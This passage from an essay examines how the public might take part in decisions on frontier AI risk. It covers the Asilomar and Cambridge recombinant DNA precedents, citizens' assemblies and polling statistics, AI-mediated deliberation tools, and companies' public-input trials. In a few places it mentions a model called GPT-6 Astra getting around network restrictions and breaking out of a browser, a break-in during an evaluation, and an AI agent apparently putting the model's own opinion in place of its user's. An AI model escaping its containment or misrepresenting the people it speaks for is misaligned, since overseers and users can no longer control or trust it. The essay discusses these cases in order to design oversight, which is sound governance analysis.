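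Experts might also handle moral disagreement with a rule called "maximise expected choiceworthiness". They give each moral view a weight, score every option under every view, and choose the option with the best weighted total. General release of the invented cyber model discussed earlier would prevent 12 attacks and cause 10. Release scores +2 if all attacks count equally and −2 if attacks on hospitals count double. An ethicist who gives equal counting a weight of 60% gets 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = +0.4 and approves the release. One who gives it 40% gets −0.4 and refuses. The rule makes each ethicist consistent, but someone still has to choose the weights, and the ethicists have no obvious claim to choose them for everyone else.

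Letting people choose among models works much better for an assistant's manners than for the risk of an attack. Someone who dislikes an assistant's manners can switch to another, but a patient can't stop her hospital from being a target, and more models on the market would give attackers more to choose from. Other people expose her to that risk without her agreement and she can't avoid it, though this isn't quite coercion, because it doesn't stop her from doing anything. The public's claim to a say is therefore strongest for risks that people can't avoid, and weaker for features of a product they can stop using.

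Steingrüber and Baum conclude that either approach alone may not be enough, and that a mixture may suit at least some uses. In one version, the public says which considerations matter, and experts add any the public missed or veto some. Letting experts add considerations seems harmless, but a veto could give them back the final decision, so anyone who proposes one should say when experts may use it.

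### Asilomar, where scientists set their own limits

The closest precedent is the 1970s dispute over recombinant DNA, genetic material that scientists make by joining DNA from different sources. Fredrickson (1991) tells the scientists' side in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. He ran the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of this research, for much of the dispute, so he isn't a neutral observer.

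In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to join DNA from a monkey virus to bacterial genes. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. A colleague, Robert Pollack, phoned to object that the experiment would put the virus's genes into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg postponed that part of the work. Three years later, he led a committee that asked scientists worldwide to hold off on experiments that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and on experiments that used DNA from animal viruses.

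In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide how to resume the research. Berg chose the final list of participants. The 16 journalists he let in agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. On the third day an activist group, Science for the People, circulated an open letter saying that decisions about the research "must not be made without public participation". The conference never formally discussed the letter. That evening, lawyers told the scientists that the public would insist on a say, and described what the courts might do after an accident. Fredrickson recalls that this only made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish the job themselves.

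The organisers wrote a statement overnight that allowed most work to resume, with safeguards matched to the estimated hazard, but held some experiments back. Berg called the vote on it as the lunch bell rang, while one participant protested that he hadn't seen the final wording. Only four or five people voted against the statement. The next day an NIH committee adopted it as interim rules for laboratories with federal support.

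Scientists deserve some credit for agreeing to slow down work that could make their careers. But nearly everyone who decided how much risk other people should bear worked in the field. Science for the People later argued, in *Dealing With Experts*, that scientists close to a breakthrough may face different benefits and risks from those of most working people. The NIH widened the discussion a little in February 1976. By its own account, members from law, ethics and consumer affairs attended a special meeting on its draft guidelines, and public witnesses commented. The NIH published its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* on 23 June 1976, and they governed the research it supported.

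### The Cambridge review board

That same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on a laboratory that Harvard planned to renovate for this research. The laboratory would operate at "P3", the second-highest of four levels of physical containment. According to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Mayor Alfred Vellucci told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room didn't know their abbreviations. Questioners asked whether the risk was zero. The scientists answered with probabilities, which the local news site Cambridge Day (2026) says were poorly received.

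In July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise it. It later extended the moratorium by three months, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

James Sullivan, the city manager, chose the members. In a letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) explained that he had rejected a board of supporters and opponents because they would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He had also rejected a board of scientists because the dispute was among scientists, most of them had a fixed view, and people worried about scientists controlling research in which they had a personal interest.

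He appointed nine residents instead. They were the city's health commissioner, a doctor certified in infectious diseases, a public health nurse, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a structural engineer, an environmental policy scholar, a businessman who had been mayor, a former councillor who had chaired the health committee, and a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee. (Time's *Doomsday* counts eight members and Cambridge Day counts seven, perhaps because the membership changed.) None of them did biological research, but several knew a good deal about public health. The board is therefore better evidence about capable outsiders than about a random sample of residents.

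Its members met twice a week for four months, according to Cambridge Day, which would make about 35 meetings. They worked like a jury and heard arguments from both sides. Sullivan had given them the NIH guidelines and material from supporters and opponents. He also let them hire scientific consultants with his approval, request laboratory plans and reports from the universities' own safety committees, and take questions from residents.

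Sullivan had asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health, which sounds like a question for specialists. The board reported in December 1976 that the research could go ahead under certain conditions. These were largely about who would watch the laboratories, who needed training, and what the universities had to look for, which were much better questions for people who weren't biologists.

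The council passed the conditions into law by 9–0 on 7 February 1977. City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding and added several requirements:

- Institutions had to write a safety manual and train all laboratory staff.
- Each institution's safety committee had to include technicians and at least one outsider approved by the city's Health Policy Board.
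- P3 experiments had to use organisms that the NIH had certified for a second, biological layer of containment, known as EK2. The idea is to use organisms that are unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.
- Institutions had to test the new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
- They also had to try to detect whether organisms had survived in laboratory workers' bodies, and report unusual illnesses to the city.
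- Experiments that needed stronger containment than P3 with EK2 were banned.

Time called these standards "only slightly more strict" than the federal ones. That may be fair for the containment requirements, but the city's law covered every laboratory in Cambridge, while the federal guidelines governed only research with NIH support. The city could fine a violator $200 a day and close the facility. A new city committee reviewed proposals and visited laboratories.

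The board is weak evidence that ordinary people notice what experts miss. The Harvard Crimson reported in January 1977 that the board's extra conditions came from reports by other groups studying the research. The board contributed by choosing among ideas that specialists and others had already proposed.

This case is better evidence that an accepted procedure makes decisions last. The council split 5–4 over the moratorium but voted unanimously seven months later, although the two votes were on different questions. The Harvard biologist George Wald, who opposed the research, said the board had "exercised sober judgement". His colleague Matthew Meselson, who supported it, was also impressed.

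The ordinance also lasted because the city could adjust it. Changes to the federal guidelines applied automatically, except that the city's committee had to approve any experiment that the NIH moved to a lower level of containment. This exception soon became relevant. In October 1978, The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported that the committee was inspecting Harvard's new laboratory just as the NIH prepared to relax its rules, a change that might have made the expense of the laboratory unnecessary. A later version of the law, passed in 1993 and included in the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022), still requires laboratories to follow the NIH guidelines as amended.

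Eight other cities and two states passed their own laws on DNA research, Cambridge Day reports, and about 130 biotech companies now hold permits in Cambridge. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's committee today, says local oversight was part of what attracted Biogen, an early genetic engineering company. His position gives him a reason to credit oversight, and the nearness of Harvard and MIT must have helped, but the rules didn't drive the industry away.

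### How frontier AI differs

The Cambridge board could ask to see laboratory plans, and most of the science was public anyway. Fredrickson idealises experimental science a little when he describes it as the opposite of secrecy, on the grounds that researchers earn credit by publishing. By one account he cites, Stanley Cohen made his partner Herbert Boyer promise to keep quiet about their work at a conference in 1973, and by another Boyer talked about it anyway. An AI company has much more to lose by publishing, which is why Anthropic cut so much from METR's acceleration study. A lay board would therefore have to rely on evaluators who had seen the full evidence, and would find it hard to tell whether they had described it fairly.

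The pace of AI development is a bigger obstacle. In Cambridge, P3 work stopped for about seven months, and the research question was still the same when the pause ended. By contrast, OpenAI released Astra 27 days after saying, on 7 August 2026, that it might have reached the Critical threshold. A board meeting twice a week could have met about eight times in that period, and OpenAI was already planning a successor. This is another reason for the public to set rules before a model exists. Those rules will also go out of date, so something like the Cambridge committee will need to adjust them.

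Harvard's laboratory was also in a building that the city could inspect and close, and the people closest to the danger lived in Cambridge. An AI company can train a model in one state, run it in another country and sell access almost everywhere. A city that banned training would lose the jobs and keep most of the risk. To have an effect similar to Cambridge's, a public body would need power over a market too valuable for companies to leave, and even then it would represent only some of the people at risk.

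The universities agreed to wait while the Cambridge board worked, and the NIH could attach conditions to its grants. OpenAI ended its 2026 pauses when it was satisfied, without having to wait for a public body to report.

### Where public discussion can replace experts

Public discussion can replace expert delegation for part of the work. The answer differs across four tasks.

| Task | A typical question | Can public discussion replace experts? |
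|---|---|---|
| Stating values and tolerable risk | How likely may a serious attack on a hospital be? | Yes, though experts supply the forecasts |
| Diagnosing a technical incident | How did the model get around its network restrictions? | No |
| Choosing an emergency response | Should staff stop this training run tonight? | No, but the public can set the limits beforehand |
| Reviewing past conduct | Did the company act within its limits? | Partly: experts establish the facts and the public judges them |

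Questions about values and tolerable risk suit the public because experts have no special authority on them and there is usually time for people to think. Organisers need to ask a question that has a usable answer. "Is there zero risk?" was a poor question in 1976, because an honest scientist must say no about almost anything. A better question is whether people would accept a 1-in-200 chance each year that an attack closes a local hospital for a week, in return for software flaws being found and repaired sooner. Like any mandate, the public's answer should also cover the safety margin and the burden of proof.

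Diagnosing an incident requires specialised knowledge, speed and secrecy, so it is better delegated to experts than put to a citizens' assembly. Experts can still make mistakes. OpenAI's own responders, for example, saw no need to stop the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in. The remedy for that kind of mistake is review by outside specialists, since a lay vote would probably have been slower and no more accurate.

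Emergencies are harder, because the response involves values as well as technical skill. Stopping a model may cut off hospitals that depend on it, while letting it run may endanger others. Nobody can convene an assembly that night, but one could meet months earlier and agree on limits such as these:

- Staff must stop a training run within 30 minutes of the most serious kind of alert, unless they can show that the alarm is false.
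- They must warn any outside organisation whose systems the model has reached.
- They may suspend customers' access for up to 14 days on their own authority. After that, someone outside the company must agree.
- If something happens that the limits don't cover, staff must stop the model first and then ask for instructions.

Staff could follow these limits at any hour without consulting anyone. OpenAI already had a similar 30-minute standard at the time of its September incident, when the run continued for hours after the alarm. Because the company had written the standard, it could also decide whether a breach mattered. If a public body set the limits, the company would have to explain a late stop to that body. Any emergency power should also have an end date, since people who get extra authority in a crisis may be slow to give it up.

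The public is better suited to reviewing past conduct than one might expect. Specialists must first establish what happened and when, but non-specialists can then judge whether the company behaved acceptably. For example, a lawyer can say whether the wording of OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical allowed the company to write the safeguards during the crisis, and a public panel could say whether people who had relied on the promise had reason to feel misled. The reviewers should preferably not be the people who set the limits, because they may want to defend their own work.

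Reviewers also have to avoid hindsight. Fredrickson judges Asilomar without counting the disasters that never happened or the discoveries that followed, because nobody at the meeting could have known about them. A panel reviewing Astra's release should likewise judge it on what OpenAI knew on 3 September, whether or not anyone has since used the model to attack a hospital.

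## Choosing a form of participation

A government that wants to know how much risk of an attack on a hospital people would accept could phone 1,000 of them in an evening, or pay 100 of them to spend several weekends on the question. Both methods would produce a percentage, but the phone poll would measure people's immediate opinions, while the longer process would measure what they think after studying the question.

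A *mini-public* is a group of people, drawn by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence and deliberate. A *citizens' assembly* is a mini-public that meets over several sessions and writes recommendations. In a *deliberative poll*, organisers survey a random sample of people, brief them, have them discuss the subject in small groups, and survey them again. The table compares these with more familiar methods.

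| Format | Who takes part | Usual size and length | Cost | What the result can claim to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | A sample, weighted to match the population | 1,000 to 3,500 people, for a few minutes | Low | What the public thinks now |
| Open consultation | Anyone who chooses to reply | Hundreds or thousands, for a few minutes | Low, apart from reading the replies | What worries the people who replied |
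| Deliberative poll | A random sample of people willing to attend | A few hundred, for a day or a weekend | High | What the public might think if it knew more |
| Citizens' assembly | Volunteers, picked by lot to match the population | 40 to 150, for several days or weekends | High | The reasoned advice of a cross-section |
| Referendum | Every registered voter who turns out | Often millions, for one vote | Highest | The voters' decision on one question |

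For the hospital question, a sensible sequence would be an open consultation to collect possible harms, then an assembly to weigh them and propose a limit, and then a poll to find out whether people who weren't in the assembly accept the limit.

Costs are hard to compare. The British think tank Demos is running a €1 million trial with two councils, which it describes in *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*. The first round, on social care in the London borough of Camden, collected more than 1,200 open replies. Organisers then chose 41 of those residents by lot for three online sessions. Because the budget covers more than that one panel, it doesn't show what a single assembly costs. Participants' time is easier to count. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends discussing how their county should use AI.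 They put in a total of more than 1,000 hours, or about 25 hours each. A ten-minute poll of 1,000 people takes about 170 hours of participants' time in total.

Open consultations are good for finding people with relevant experience. After the Los Angeles fires, the state programme Engaged California invited more than 3,000 affected residents to help set priorities for rebuilding, and received over 2,500 comments. *California wants to hear from you* (Cosio Moreno and Krumrei, 2026) describes that exercise and a newer one that asks every Californian about AI and jobs. The replies may reveal harms that no official had considered. But people with strong feelings and free time are more likely to reply, so the share of replies in favour of a rule is a poor estimate of the share of Californians who want it.

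A referendum carries the most authority of any form of participation but gives the least detail about what voters want. In 1978 Austrians voted on whether to start up a completed nuclear power station. About 50.5% voted no, and it never opened. The ballot gave voters no way to approve the station on the condition that hospitals were repaired first. Companies release frontier models far more often than a country could hold national votes, so a referendum would suit a lasting rule better than a decision about a single release.

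### How far a sample can stand for the public

Pollsters usually quote a margin of error wide enough to include the true figure in 95% of samples. For a simple random sample of n people, the margin is at most about 0.98/√n.

| People drawn at random | Margin of error | Chance of including nobody from a group that is 1% of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15.5 points | 67% |
| 100 | 9.8 points | 37% |
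| 150 | 8.0 points | 22% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 0.004% |

Suppose 55 members of a randomly selected assembly of 100 vote for a pause in AI development. If the whole public had the same discussion, anywhere from 45% to 65% could plausibly vote that way, so the result isn't good evidence of a majority. Organisers would need 400 people to halve the margin of error. An assembly of 100 is better at showing which arguments persuade people than at measuring closely divided opinion.

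The last column is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for each person drawn. If patients who need hospital treatment every week make up 1% of the population, a random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of including none of them. A poll of 1,000 would include about ten, but the margin of error for those ten would be 31 points, too wide to draw useful conclusions about their views.

*Stratified selection* partly solves this problem. Organisers divide the population by traits such as age, sex, region and education, then fill seats from each group in proportion to its size. A panel of 100 will then always have about 50 women, whereas an unlucky simple random draw might select only 40. Stratifying reduces the margin of error only if the traits predict people's opinions, and the reduction is usually small. Suppose half the population is under 50, and 70% of people under 50 want a pause, compared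 with 30% of older people. Stratifying by age would cut the margin for a panel of 100 from 9.8 points to 9.0. A group that makes up 1% of the population would still get only one seat, so organisers may need to add seats for its members or invite them as witnesses.

Stratified selection does much less about people who refuse to take part. According to Participedia, a database of public participation projects, organisers of an afternoon of deliberation commissioned by Taiwan's digital ministry texted 200,000 randomly generated mobile numbers and received 1,760 valid replies. In the end, 447 people joined the discussions, about one for every 450 messages. Some of the numbers may not have been in use, so the refusal rate was probably lower than these figures suggest.

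Suppose that half the public wants a pause in frontier AI development, and that 1.2% of those people answer a message inviting them to join a panel, against 0.8% of everyone else. Then 60% of the volunteers want a pause. A lottery among the volunteers keeps that 60% on average, and sending ten times as many messages doesn't change it. Balancing the panel by age and sex won't help if the same difference in response rates exists within every age group and sex. Organisers can reduce the problem by paying people and by following up with those who don't answer. They can also ask volunteers for their opinions beforehand and match the panel to a good poll, as Climate Assembly UK did in 2020 with concern about climate change, though this corrects only for the opinions they ask about.

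Polls have the same difficulty. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, weights its answers to match census figures and the 2024 presidential vote. Weighting generally makes a sample less precise. CBS News (2026) gives a margin of error of 2.7 points for a poll of 2,064 adults, although the formula for a simple random sample gives 2.2. The poll is therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,300.

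### What the polls show

In most 2026 polls, the most common view among Americans was that AI was moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) report their own surveys. The other polls come from news coverage. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a survey by the Economist and YouGov, and Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) covers one for a group launched by the politician Alex Bores. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* covers Politico's poll, and Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) covers AP-NORC's.

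| Poll in 2026 | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | Whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| Quinnipiac, March | How the pace compares with what people expected | 51% faster, 38% about as fast, 8% not as fast |
| Economist/YouGov, May | The pace of AI development | 71% too fast |
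| Bores's group, September | The pace of AI development | About 50% too fast |
| Politico, September | Whether to pause or continue developing more advanced models | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| AP-NORC, October | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast |

The figures for "too fast" range from about 50% to 71%, a wider spread than sampling error would normally produce. Opinion may have moved between polls, but the answer choices can also matter a good deal. Pew allowed people to say they weren't sure, and 16% did. Three-quarters of the rest said "too quickly", so a poll without a "not sure" option could have reported 75% from the same public. Bores's group surveyed registered voters, who differ from adults in general. Quinnipiac asked about surprise, and people can be surprised by AI's progress and delighted with it. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial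 intelligence* (2026) warns that wording and question order can influence results, in addition to sampling error. Pew Research Center (2026) tries to cancel order effects by reversing the first two answers for some respondents.

Rose (2026) reports in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that nearly 8 in 10 Americans think it is urgent for the government to act on AI regulation. Rose also cites another survey, in which people trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to set the rules. Gold reports that voters of both parties want the public, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, to decide AI's future. If the survey offered only those two choices, the result isn't very surprising. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about. Support for public control therefore seems broad, but it may not be strong enough to change many votes.

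Changes in opinion over time need extra caution. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had cooled, most of all among young adults, after two years of improvement. But any comparison of two surveys includes the error from both. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers one survey of 1,330 people and a later one of 1,320. By the simple formula, each has a margin of about 2.7 points, but the difference between them has a margin of 3.8 points, so a rise from 60% to 63% could easily be due to chance.

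None of the questions in the table includes the length of a pause or what people would give up for it. Someone who wants to delay a chatbot by a month and someone who would ban all further training could both answer "too fast".

### First reactions and considered views

People's first answers can change a great deal when they learn more. In September 2019, 523 Americans travelled to Dallas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) reports that they read briefing materials vetted by experts from both parties, talked in moderated small groups, and questioned panels of competing specialists. Among Republicans, support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21% after they looked at the cost. The parties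 moved closer together on 22 of the 26 most partisan proposals. Bzdek relies heavily on James Fishkin, who invented the method and has an interest in its success, but these changes are very large.

They also show why a considered view can't be treated as current opinion. The 40% describes Republicans who had studied the subject together, not those who would vote in the next election. First opinions on frontier AI may be even less settled than opinions on immigration. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that in November 2025, 38% of Americans never used AI for personal activities. These people may still have sound views about the risk of an attack, but many will be judging the technology from other people's reports.

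According to Brookings, the first national deliberation on AI in the United States was the Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence, which the political scientist Baobao Zhang organised with the Center for New Democratic Processes in October 2023. In *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024), she writes that 40 randomly selected residents of 21 states met by video over eight days. They heard from eight computer scientists and AI ethicists, and discussed AI systems that use search histories, health records, images of faces and administrative data. The organisers paid participants for their time, according to the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub.

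The members valued AI's help with medical diagnosis but worried about errors and discrimination. They agreed that a system that violates people's rights does serious harm even when it is "technically correct". A majority wanted government agencies and courts, rather than developers, to decide who is responsible when AI causes harm. By the end, nearly all felt informed enough to explain what AI is and does.

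Zhang's account gives no before-and-after figures, so it doesn't show how far opinions moved. Feeling informed is also weaker evidence than passing a test, and a majority of 40 can be as few as 21 people. Still, the members could discuss the subject sensibly, which fits earlier research. Hennen cites several studies of lay panels in which people used expert knowledge rationally, gave reasons for their ethical positions, and sometimes changed their minds.

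In later deliberations, the Snohomish assembly approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, and a European Union panel of about 150 people from all 27 member states made 23. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that the EU panel held three sessions on democracy over three months, with AI among the topics, before making its recommendations. None of these groups appears to have considered how much risk to accept from a frontier model, or how long to delay one. Claims by chief executives or senators about what the public wants on those questions rest mostly on people's first reactions.

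### Whether experts steer the panel

If Zhang had invited eight hospital managers or eight start-up founders to testify, the members might have left with different worries. People new to a subject can be easy to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) measured opinions at an event at Harvard. Among people who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. The self-described experts who changed their estimates all lowered them, but the sample included few experts. By contrast, a forum sponsored by Meta left people more positive about AI, and Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes the shift as especially notable among newcomers. The two events covered different questions, so both groups may have learned something true, but whoever chooses the material evidently has a lot of influence.

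Critics of lay panels make the stronger claim that experts' way of reasoning crowds out the lay point of view. Hennen argues that lay people depend on experts even more without a briefing, and that a panel which drops a naive or implausible idea after hearing the evidence has done its job. He thinks the members of an Austrian panel understood their role quite well when they decided that they couldn't speak for the general public because they now knew too much.

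He concedes that organisers can manipulate a panel through the choice of members, topics and moderators. Even honest moderators may cut a discussion short because they need a presentable statement by the end. He compares manipulation with scientific fraud, which nobody takes as proof that peer review is useless. He thinks much depends on who runs the panel, since an institution committed to independence has less reason to cheat than a contractor hired by a ministry.

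Hennen also draws on research that compares lay members to an independent jury, uncommitted people who hear competing experts. The comparison is persuasive, but a jury hears both sides because the rules of the court require it. A panel on frontier AI would need similar rules:

- Each camp chooses some of the witnesses and can correct errors in the briefing.
- Members can call witnesses of their own, much as the Cambridge review board could hire consultants.
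- The organiser is independent of the companies and publishes everything the members read, except material that would help attackers.
- A comparison group answers the same surveys without attending. In Norway, for instance, people in general reported knowing more about AI in 2023 than in 2021, so a panel that met in between could have taken credit for a change that was happening anyway.

A government worried about steering could also run two panels, with briefings from different camps, and compare the results. With 100 people in each panel, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 14 percentage points, so the comparison would detect only heavy steering. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) offers some reason for optimism, citing research in which elites could not easily manipulate mini-publics by how they framed an issue.

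Hearing witnesses from opposing sides is useful when a question is really in dispute, such as how soon AI will automate AI research. When a fact is settled, such as whether GPT-6 Astra broke out of a browser, hearing a witness for each side would only create doubt about it.

### Groups that last longer than a weekend

Some political scientists think mini-publics rest on a mistaken picture of politics. They argue that democracy depends on lasting groups with interests of their own, such as parties, unions, churches and patients' associations, whose members accept a defeat or a poor compromise because they expect to bargain again. A mini-public brings together disinterested individuals who reason with one another and then disband, so it can't take part in later bargaining.

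One example is the algorithm used to allocate donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but they later had to include patients and donors' families, who saw the problem differently. Reaching a compromise took ten years. Some people were unhappy with it, but most of those involved could accept it, partly because they had been dealing with one another for so long.

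This is a good reason not to replace parties and associations with lotteries, but a weaker reason not to have an assembly advise them. Ten years is several generations of frontier models. The people most exposed to a cyberattack also have trouble organising, because most of next year's hospital patients don't yet know they will be patients. AI companies know their interests and can pay lobbyists. A lottery at least gives some of those future patients a seat. *From Clicks to Consensus* notes that Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen have made mini-publics permanent, and a permanent body can check a year later whether anyone acted on its advice. It would still lack members who campaign for its conclusions, so an assembly on AI should probably hear from patients' groups and unions early, and give them something they can use in their bargaining.

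### AI mediators and AI representatives

Assemblies are small partly because reading, listening and summarising take so long. The Habermas Machine is a language model that does some of that work. It reads what each member of a group has written, drafts a statement they might all accept, and revises it after they criticise the draft. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in a large British study from 2024 preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators.

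The study included a "virtual citizens' assembly" of people chosen to match the UK population. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) reports that members attended three weekly one-hour sessions and heard no expert testimony. In groups of four or five, they had five minutes to write down an opinion, and a full round on one question took about 15 minutes. The study is good evidence that a model can draft wording people like, but it provides very little evidence about whether such a group could judge the risk of a cyberattack, since its members had almost no opportunity to learn anything.

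A summary can also be popular but unfair. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, notes that nobody in a very large online discussion can react to every idea, so software has to select what each person sees and what goes into the summary. Suppose 60 of 100 people approve of ideas A, B and C, while the other 40 approve of D and E. A summary with room for three ideas could list the most popular ones, A, B and C, which leaves 40 people out, or it could list A, B and D, which includes something each group supports. Choosing between these summaries is a political decision that an engineer may make without noticing. Grossi finds that hardly anyone has studied which algorithms these platforms should use.

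Habermolt, a public website that Low and colleagues built, lets an AI agent take part in deliberations in a person's place. The agent interviews its user, keeps notes on her views, and joins deliberations while she is away. It writes an opinion in her name, can propose a group statement, and ranks the proposed statements. The site then picks the winning statement with a voting rule that compares every pair.

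The results are not encouraging so far. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic, with average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649 out of a maximum of 1, though only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. The agents may have been giving the underlying model's opinion instead of their users'. Users are supposed to catch such errors, but only eight of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through the site's own agents ever revised one.

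Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing the group's statement, and concluded that statements most agents could accept tended to be vague. The site's own method scored about 2 out of 5 for being concrete enough to act on, while a model told to be specific scored between 3 and 4. Two AI judges estimated how well each statement represented the agents, but the researchers didn't ask the users themselves. One judge preferred the specific version to a standard summary in 26% of clear-cut comparisons, and the other preferred it in 87%.

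Using AI agents to deliberate about frontier AI also creates a conflict of interest. Habermolt's agents run on a Google model, so a Google product would represent the public in a deliberation about how fast Google should proceed. Survey research also suggests that people are less willing to join a deliberation when AI helps to run it. For a question such as how much risk hospitals should bear, organisers could reasonably use AI to sort thousands of replies, provided that members can read the originals and correct the summaries. The members should still hear the witnesses and write the answer themselves.

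## What AI companies have done with public input

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all asked members of the public how AI should behave, and a few of the answers have influenced the rules for released models. None of the companies' main trials let people help decide how much risk to accept, how fast to train models or when to release them.

| Trial | Question | Participants | Where the answers went |
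|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, December 2022 | What to do about bullying and harassment in the metaverse | 6,488 people in 32 countries | Advice to Meta |
| Meta, October 2023 | Which principles should guide AI chatbots | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Advice to Meta |
| Anthropic, 2023 | What rules a chatbot should follow | 1,002 US adults | A research model, and one clause in the training of a released model |
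| Meta, October 2024 | How AI agents should deal with users | 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa | Advice to Meta |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Which answers to sensitive requests are best | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Changes to the Model Spec |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | What people hope for and fear from AI | 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries | Published research |

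### Meta's forums

The forums in the table are deliberative polls that Meta runs with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Their subjects have followed Meta's products, starting with the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds Meta was building in 2022, and then chatbots. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) explains that the next forum discussed AI agents that act on users' behalf because users had begun to try them. The November 2025 forum covered wearable AI, such as glasses. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that participants considered the trade-offs of sharing their data, and covers who should decide on the use of AI glasses in different places. The lab also compared the participants with a control group.

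The 2023 chatbot forum is the best known. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives the Stanford team's full results. Most participants in each of the four countries thought AI had had a positive impact, according to Social Media Today. An NBC News story, *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*, reports that 49.8% of the 393 American participants thought so beforehand and more than half did afterwards. The American figure started only about one person short of a majority, so its rise above half is not very impressive in itself.

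Outsiders cannot easily trace any particular feature of a Meta product to one of these forums. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Jennifer Broxmeyer (2024), a governance director at Meta, gives a broader reason for holding them: the company publishes the results so that other companies, researchers and governments can use them too. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the company was still working out how best to bring in "these types of democratic inputs", but that its commitment was "very real". A forum could well change a product team's mind without anyone announcing it, but the participants would then be unable to tell whether they had been ignored.

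The Stanford lab has since organised a joint forum on AI agents for several companies, including Meta. Sharing a forum makes it harder for any one company to pick convenient questions or hide an unwelcome answer, although the companies could still avoid a subject they all disliked.

### How a thousand Americans wrote a constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public involvement in technology, let a sample of Americans write the rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues, who ran the trial, describe it in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

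1. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography.
2. The participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, using an online platform called Polis. Each could agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes they could add statements of their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each.
3. Staff removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. From these they selected the ones with the widest support.
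4. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
5. They trained one model on the resulting Public constitution and another on the Standard constitution that Anthropic was using for Claude. The training method, Constitutional AI, has a model compare possible answers and pick the one that better fits a written principle. Those choices then guide further training.
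6. They compared the two models, which were otherwise identical.

To measure support, Polis sorted the voters into groups that tended to vote alike. It found two, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement then got a score for *group-aware consensus* (GAC), based on the estimated chance that a random member of each group would agree with it:

GAC = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

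Suppose group A contains two-thirds of the voters. If all of group A and 64% of group B agree with a statement, 88% of all voters support it, but its score is 0.64. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores about 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would enter the constitution, even though it has slightly less support overall.

The legal paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nevertheless describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". The scoring was meant to prevent majority rule, and it does protect a large group that votes differently from the rest. It does little for a small minority, such as people with a rare disability, if its members are scattered across both groups. But the paper credits Constitutional AI with making a model's values easier to debate than they are under methods that rely on the unpublished choices of paid raters. Anyone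 can read a list of principles and object to one.

### What the staff chose, and what difference the public made

Huang and colleagues are unusually open about how many decisions they had to make. They limited participation to people who had read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. In a March 2023 survey they cite, 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large minority of the people chatbots would affect.

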